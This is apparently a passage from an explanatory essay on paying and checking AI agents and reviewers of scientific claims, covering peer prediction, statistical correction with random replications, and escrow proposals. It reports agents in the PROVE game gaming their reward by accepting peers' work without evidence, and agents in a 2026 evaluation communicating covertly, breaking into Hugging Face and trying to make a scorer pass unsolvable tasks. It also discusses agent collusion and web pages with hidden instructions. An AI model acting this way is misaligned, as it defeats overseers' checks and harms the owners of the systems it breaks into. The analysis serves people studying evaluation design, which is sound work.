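Training also makes the model more confident about each question, so the outcome depends on whether the questions settle before the shared bias grows too large. With N questions, each question's own part gets only 1/N of the training, while all N questions push the shared bias. Adding questions therefore makes each one take longer to settle and gives the bias more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, the collapse came when λ²N × ln(0.096/F) reached about 2.6, where λ is the strength of the shared bias and F is the initial push. If λ is 0.2, this happens at roughly 90 questions when the model starts at 60% confidence and at nearly 500 when it starts at 70%. Nobody knows the right λ for a large language model, so these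 figures only illustrate the effect.

Ding also tested the idea in a small neural network. Removing the shared bias prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than predicting a collapse every time. The theory probably identifies a real cause without being accurate enough for an organizer to work out how many questions are safe.

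If the theory is right, forecasts of replication are a risky case. There are thousands of claims, each with two possible answers, and an honest forecaster will give many of them a probability between 21% and 79%, the range where a shared bias grows. The damage would also be harder to notice than in mathematics, because a model that answered "will replicate" to every SCORE claim would still be right about half the time.

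### Agents that stop checking each other

Separate agents can reach the same kind of empty agreement without proposing a deal. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a ten-episode game in which two AI agents each solve a task and then check the other's work. The rules let an agent accept the other's work only if it has received the complete log, which usually has at least 3,000 characters. The agents can send each other only about 1,000, so rejection is the only verdict that follows the rules.

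After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth and get 10 points for each one that did. If an agent's partner is right with probability p, accepting without the log earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). In the experiment the agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting without the log earned about 8.7 points on average, and rejecting, as the rule required, earned about 1.3.

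The agents learned this from experience. They kept private notes between episodes, and after the game marked several correct rejections as wrong, they wrote down reasons to relax the rule. Luo and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues, who designed the game, saw agents accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models. No agent did so in the first episode.

Penalizing the agents for accepting bad work isn't a reliable solution, because more competent agents gain less by checking and so need a larger penalty. At 87% accuracy, the extra penalty for accepting a wrong answer would have to be more than 11 times the ordinary reward, and at 95% it would have to be 36 times.

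The game is artificial because its feedback contradicts its rules. But organizers who score AI reviewers on later results could also reward them for always accepting when most of the work is sound. That incentive should be weaker for published social science, where about half of the claims replicate and always accepting earns no more than always rejecting. It would be strong for routine checks of code or data, which good agents usually get right.

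Luo and colleagues removed most of the problem by training a 27B model with a different reward. An agent lost a point for accepting work without the log, whether or not the work was right, and lost nothing for rejecting it. In new sequences of tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted work without evidence fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable drop in performance on their own tasks. When the agents could send complete logs, the share of verdicts in which an agent had the log and accepted the work rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the model had not simply learned to reject everything. The method requires software that can confirm the log arrived. It rewards agents for having the evidence and, once they have it, for judging the work correctly.

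Agents can also coordinate by communicating, even when their operators try to prevent it. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI used a software repository as a message board and together broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Luo and colleagues cite an independent investigation which found that the agents were trying to make the evaluation's scorer mark unsolvable tasks as passed.

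### A bloc that gained nothing

Some peer methods do resist a group that agrees for no good reason. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) used one to choose which web pages an AI search tool should trust. A language model splits a draft answer into separate claims and records whether each page supports or contradicts each one. The tool scores the pages with Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, which subtracts the pages' agreement across different claims from their agreement about the same claim. The claims used to score a page come from other pages, so its author can't choose easy ones. The tool drops pages with low scores and writes the answer from the rest.

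On 1,299 questions from the ClashEval dataset, summaries made with the peer method led to correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 16% for ordinary summaries and 38% for summaries that kept only the claims most pages supported. Jiang and colleagues then added four pages that contradicted every claim. Scoring by majority agreement rewarded these pages and also ranked a page with hidden instructions to the AI above the truthful ones. The peer method scored the four pages near zero and still ranked the truthful pages highest.

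This is good evidence that subtracting agreement across different claims works in practice as well as in theory. The subtraction would also give no credit to an agent that accepts every piece of work, or to a model that always answers "1". But the experiment had favourable conditions. For each question, the researchers had written five pages with the right answer and only two with a wrong one. The four added pages also gave the same answer every time, which is the simplest possible strategy.

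A cleverer bloc could copy a single list that supports a random half of the claims and contradicts the rest. Its members would match on every claim but on only half of the mismatched pairs, so each would score 0.5 against the others. If half the claims are true and the five truthful pages each make independent mistakes on 10% of them, those pages would score 0.32 against each other. Averaged over all the pages, the four copies would score about 0.15 and the truthful pages about 0.13. Both are well above the tool's 0.06 threshold, so the tool would keep the bloc.

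## Can a few real checks keep a cheap proxy honest?

The copied pages in the last example would earn good peer scores, but checking them against the facts would show that about half their statements are wrong. Organizers who can afford only a few dozen replications can use those replications for this kind of check. They score every claim with a cheap proxy, such as an AI reviewer, and replicate a random sample of the claims to measure how far off the proxy is.

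### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an average, it needs only a subtraction:

Corrected average = average of the proxy over all claims − average of (proxy − real result) over the checked claims

Suppose an AI reviewer predicts that 62% of 1,000 claims will replicate. The organizers pick 50 of the claims at random and replicate them. The reviewer had predicted that 32 of the 50 (64%) would replicate, but only 26 (52%) do. Its rate on the sample is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the replication rate for all 1,000 claims is 62 − 12 = 50%.

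This works no matter how biased the reviewer is or why, because its average error on a random sample is, in expectation, its average error on all the claims. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula. It requires that the checked and unchecked claims come from the same population, and that nobody has trained the reviewer on the checked results. If developers tune it on those 50 claims, its error will look smaller on them than it is on the rest.

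The 95% interval around the corrected average is roughly

± 1.96 × √(variance of the proxy's error / number checked + variance of the proxy / number scored)

Suppose that, of the 50 claims, the reviewer passed nine that failed to replicate and rejected three that replicated. The interval is then about 13 points either way, so the real rate could be anywhere from 37% to 63%. Nearly all of that width comes from the first term, so having the reviewer score a million more claims would hardly narrow it. The 50 replications alone give 52%, plus or minus 14 points, so this reviewer adds very little.

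Organizers can get more out of the proxy by giving its verdicts less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the estimate that multiplies the verdicts by an adjustable weight. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a suitable weight guarantees that it is at least as precise as one based on the replications alone. Here the best weight is about 0.55, which gives an estimated replication rate of 51%, plus or minus 12 points. Of the checked claims, 72% of those the proxy passed replicated, as did 17% of those it rejected. Weighting these rates by the shares of claims that were passed (62%) and rejected (38%) gives the same estimate, since 0.62 × 72% + 0.38 × 17% = 51%.

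The table shows how the interval shrinks with more replications, assuming the reviewer scores a very large number of claims and its verdicts get the best weight.

| Claims replicated | Replications alone | With this reviewer | With a reviewer that is wrong about 5% of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 14 points | ± 12 points | ± 6 points |
| 200 | ± 7 points | ± 6 points | ± 3 points |
| 800 | ± 3.5 points | ± 3 points | ± 1.5 points |

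Halving the interval takes four times as many replications in every column. A very accurate reviewer greatly reduces the number of replications needed, but may not exist for the newest agents. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that if an AI judge is only as accurate as the model it judges, corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of true labels required.

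The corrected figure is also a replication rate, not the share of claims that are true, so any errors in the replications carry over to the estimate for all 1,000 claims.

### An agent's record and a single claim

The same formula can correct one agent's record, but only with checks on that agent's own claims. The reviewer may overrate claims by 12 points on average, but by 40 points for an agent that has learned what raises its scores. If the agent wrote 200 of the 1,000 claims, a random sample of 50 would include about ten of them, enough to measure its record only to within about 30 points. Measuring each of 20 agents to within 6 points would take about 4,000 replications with this reviewer, whereas SCORE finished replications of 164 papers.

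The method gives almost no information about any single unchecked claim. The organizers know that about 72% of the claims the reviewer passes will replicate, but they have to give each of those claims the same 72% chance, whether it is true or false.

Organizers who replicate only a few claims can still give each claim a score that is right on average, just as they can multiply payments for the few claims they test. Suppose Ana gives the school claim a probability of 0.7 and the reviewer passes it, so her Brier score against the reviewer's verdict is 0.09. But the claim would fail a replication, which would give her a score of 0.49. The organizers replicate 5% of claims, and when they do, they add 20 times the difference between the two scores. Ana therefore has a 95% chance of scoring 0.09 and a 5% chance of scoring 0.09 + 20 × 0.40 = 8.09. Her average score is 0.49, the same as the replication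 would give her.

Over thousands of claims, an agent gains nothing by fooling the reviewer. But Ana's score on this one claim will be either 0.09 or 8.09, both far from 0.49.

### Why the sample has to be random and secret

Suppose an agent writes all 1,000 claims and knows in advance which 50 the organizers will replicate. It can do careful work on those and write the other 950 to please the reviewer. If the reviewer passes 90% of both groups and 90% of the checked claims replicate, the correction is zero. The organizers will report a replication rate of 90% even if only a fifth of the other claims are sound. They should therefore draw the sample after the agent has committed to its claims.

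The agent also mustn't be able to guess which studies will be checked. If organizers usually pick studies that are quick to repeat, it can be careful with online surveys and careless with long trials. A convenient sample is misleading even when nobody is gaming it. If the reviewer is 5 points too generous on quick studies and 30 points too generous on slow ones, and the two kinds are equally common, its average error is 17.5 points. Checking only quick studies would remove just 5 of those points. SCORE's finished replications may be biased in this way, because they depended on which teams volunteered.

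Researchers who test these corrections can avoid the problem because they already have all the answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses existing sets of human judgements and reveals between 5% and 40% of them uniformly at random. If replication teams can turn down difficult studies, an organizer shouldn't expect the method to do as well as it does in such tests.

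A random sample can also miss rare frauds. If 10 of the 1,000 claims are fabricated, there is a 60% chance that none of them is among the 50 checked. Deterring the agent then depends on the penalty. If an unchecked fabrication earns $100 and the organizers check 5% of claims, the penalty has to be more than $1,900, and the agent must have that much to lose.

### Do peer scores save any checks?

Organizers who replicate 5% of claims still have to decide what to pay reviewers for the other 95%. They could pay a fixed fee or use peer prediction, which seems to get some information from the unchecked claims. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that the fixed fee is better and that adding peer prediction can increase the number of checks required.

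Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay properly takes effort, but anyone can see its length, formatting and grammar at a glance. These features may be weak evidence of its quality, but students who grade by them will agree with each other. People judging scientific claims could likewise agree by relying on confident prose or a famous journal.

Suppose reading a paper costs a reviewer $1.20 in time, and the average payments per claim are as follows:

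| What all the reviewers do | Checked | Unchecked, fixed fee | Unchecked, peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the papers | $10 | $5 | $7 |
| Judge by the prose | $4 | $5 | $10 |

Under the fixed fee, Ana gains $6 from reading when the organizers check a claim and nothing when they don't. If they check a share p of claims, she will read as long as 6p is more than 1.20, so they need to check more than 20%. This is true whatever the other reviewers do.

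Under the peer score, reviewers who judge by the prose agree perfectly and earn more on unchecked claims. Reading pays the group better only if 10p + 7(1 − p) − 1.20 exceeds 4p + 10(1 − p), where p is the share of claims checked. This requires checking 47% of claims. If disagreeing with the others cuts Ana's peer pay from $10 to $5, the organizers would have to check 56% of claims for her to read even when nobody else does.

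Gao and colleagues prove that the combination never needs fewer checks than the fixed fee if the lazy equilibrium exists and pays everyone better when reading takes no effort and nobody checks. They show that this holds, under fairly natural conditions, for twelve published peer methods, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's. Their analysis leaves out Miller and colleagues' original method, which requires the organizers to know the prior, and the Bayesian truth serum, which requires infinitely many respondents.

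The result depends heavily on the standard set for honesty. In the example, if everyone else reads the papers and nobody checks anything, Ana earns $7 − $1.20 = $5.80 by reading. If judging by the prose would earn her $5, she will read too. Peer scores can therefore keep an honest group honest without any checks. Gao and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which no way of being lazy together may pay reviewers more than reading does. That seems right for AI agents that learn from their rewards, or for copies of one model that respond to the same superficial features, but it may be too strict for a group of conscientious people.

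*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that Gao and colleagues' conclusion depends on three restrictive assumptions. First, they add up payments claim by claim, although a tournament that ranks reviewers can motivate them for less money. Second, they fix the payment for a checked claim, although larger payments would allow fewer checks. Third, they assume that all lazy reviewers see the same low-effort signal.

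Larger payments change the numbers in the example but not the ranking. If the organizers triple the payments for checked claims, the fixed-fee design needs to check 7% of claims and the peer design 20%. Tournaments are a more serious objection. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, 50 agents competed for payments based on rank. At moderate effort, two simple peer methods motivated them better than checking 60% of the tasks would have, while three more sophisticated methods did slightly worse than checking 50%. Kong's determinant method performed poorly because its scores were noisy.

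However, these simulations don't test the situation that worried Gao and colleagues. The laziest agents gave independent random answers, so they had no cheap signal to agree on, and the simulations assumed that every agent reported honestly. Xu and colleagues say that cheap signals may still be a very strong objection to peer prediction because they exist in many real settings. One proposed remedy is to pay careful reviewers for also predicting what careless ones will say.

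*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a later summary by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, says that the fixed-fee design worked well over three years in a large class. A teaching assistant can mark an essay far faster than a team can replicate a study, so organizers of scientific scoring will be able to make fewer checks. The summary also suggests making the chance of a check depend on the reports, which would let organizers check more often when reviewers agree suspiciously well.

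### Buying true answers where the model is probably wrong

If the aim is to train a model rather than measure one, a random sample may not be the best set of claims to check. Majority-vote training tends to cause collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by obtaining the true answers to a few well-chosen mathematics problems.

In each round of training, the model makes several attempts at every problem in a batch. Two small classifiers then sort the problems, using the spread of answers, the length of the attempts and the model's internal activity:

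1. One classifier estimates how likely the majority answer is to be right. The most reliable majority answers become training labels, with less weight if the classifier is less sure.
2. For the other problems, another classifier estimates how much the training signal would change if the true answer replaced the majority answer.
3. The system buys the true answers where it expects the largest change, up to 20% of all problems.
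4. It drops the remaining problems, and uses the purchased answers to improve both classifiers.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three sizes of the open model Qwen3.

| Training labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
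| True answers for a selected 20%, unreliable votes dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Obtaining a random 20% of the answers did not help, while the selective method closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority votes and full labels. Much of the benefit seems to come from dropping bad labels. The random method did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the obtained answers, without the majority votes. When the other majority votes stayed in, even choosing answers with perfect knowledge of which corrections mattered most gave only 39.5% on the 8B model. With 40% of the answers, the 1.7B model matched full labelling.

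Mathematics problems suit this method because their true answers are exact and available at once, so the classifiers can learn from them in every round. If each answer came from a replication that took a year and was sometimes wrong, the classifiers would learn much more slowly.

Organizers also can't use the purchased answers to estimate how accurate the majority votes are, because the system chose problems where it predicted the votes would be wrong. Those answers also wouldn't reveal an agent that had learned to look reliable to the classifier, since the system would stop checking its work. An organizer who can run 200 replications could let the classifier choose 150 of them and draw the other 50 at random from all the claims.

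### Holding back payment until a replication succeeds

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a market where AI agents sell findings and earn royalties that depend partly on replication. When a finding starts to earn money, a smart contract (a program that makes payments automatically when set conditions are met) would lock part of the income in escrow, and the market would offer a bounty for an independent replication. Specialized auditing agents would design the test, and an outside laboratory would run it. The agent that sold the finding would get the escrowed money only if the replication succeeded. If the replication failed, the system would notify everyone who had built on the finding.

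All of this is a proposal, and the paper reports no trial of escrow or bounties. The evidence it cites for scientific markets is about forecasting replications, which is a different use of money.

The details it leaves open matter a lot. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 false findings with $10,000 in escrow for each. If 2.5% of them replicate by chance, it still collects $250,000. The agent profits if the findings cost almost nothing to produce and somebody else pays for the replications, but not if it has to fund each bounty itself. The checks would also cover only findings that earn royalties, so they wouldn't be a random sample and couldn't correct an average over all the agent's claims.

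The contract also needs evidence of what happened in the laboratory. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone could report a fabricated result to release the money, and they suggest instruments that sign their measurements cryptographically. Signed data would still be misleading if someone tampered with the sample or the sensor.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent that proposes a finding and the agent that audits it could collude to confirm a false result and share the escrow. To prevent this, they would assign auditors by lottery and hide the proposer's identity from them. Each auditor would commit to a sealed verdict before seeing the others', and agents caught colluding would lose their reputation, their permissions and the money their institution had staked. They think these measures would make collusion highly unlikely. But hiding the proposer's identity will be difficult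 if the finding is already public and earning royalties. An auditor built on the same model as the proposer may also confirm a false finding without colluding, because it makes the same mistake.

Organizers could send a random tenth of the confirmed findings to a second laboratory. If the two agents split $10,000 and the second test always exposes a false confirmation, the auditor has a 90% chance of keeping $5,000. The bribe is a bad bet only if the auditor would lose more than $45,000 when caught. A large institution could put up that much for each audit, but a small laboratory probably couldn't. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the deposits they propose for sellers of negative results, which would favour institutions that can afford to lock up money for a long time.
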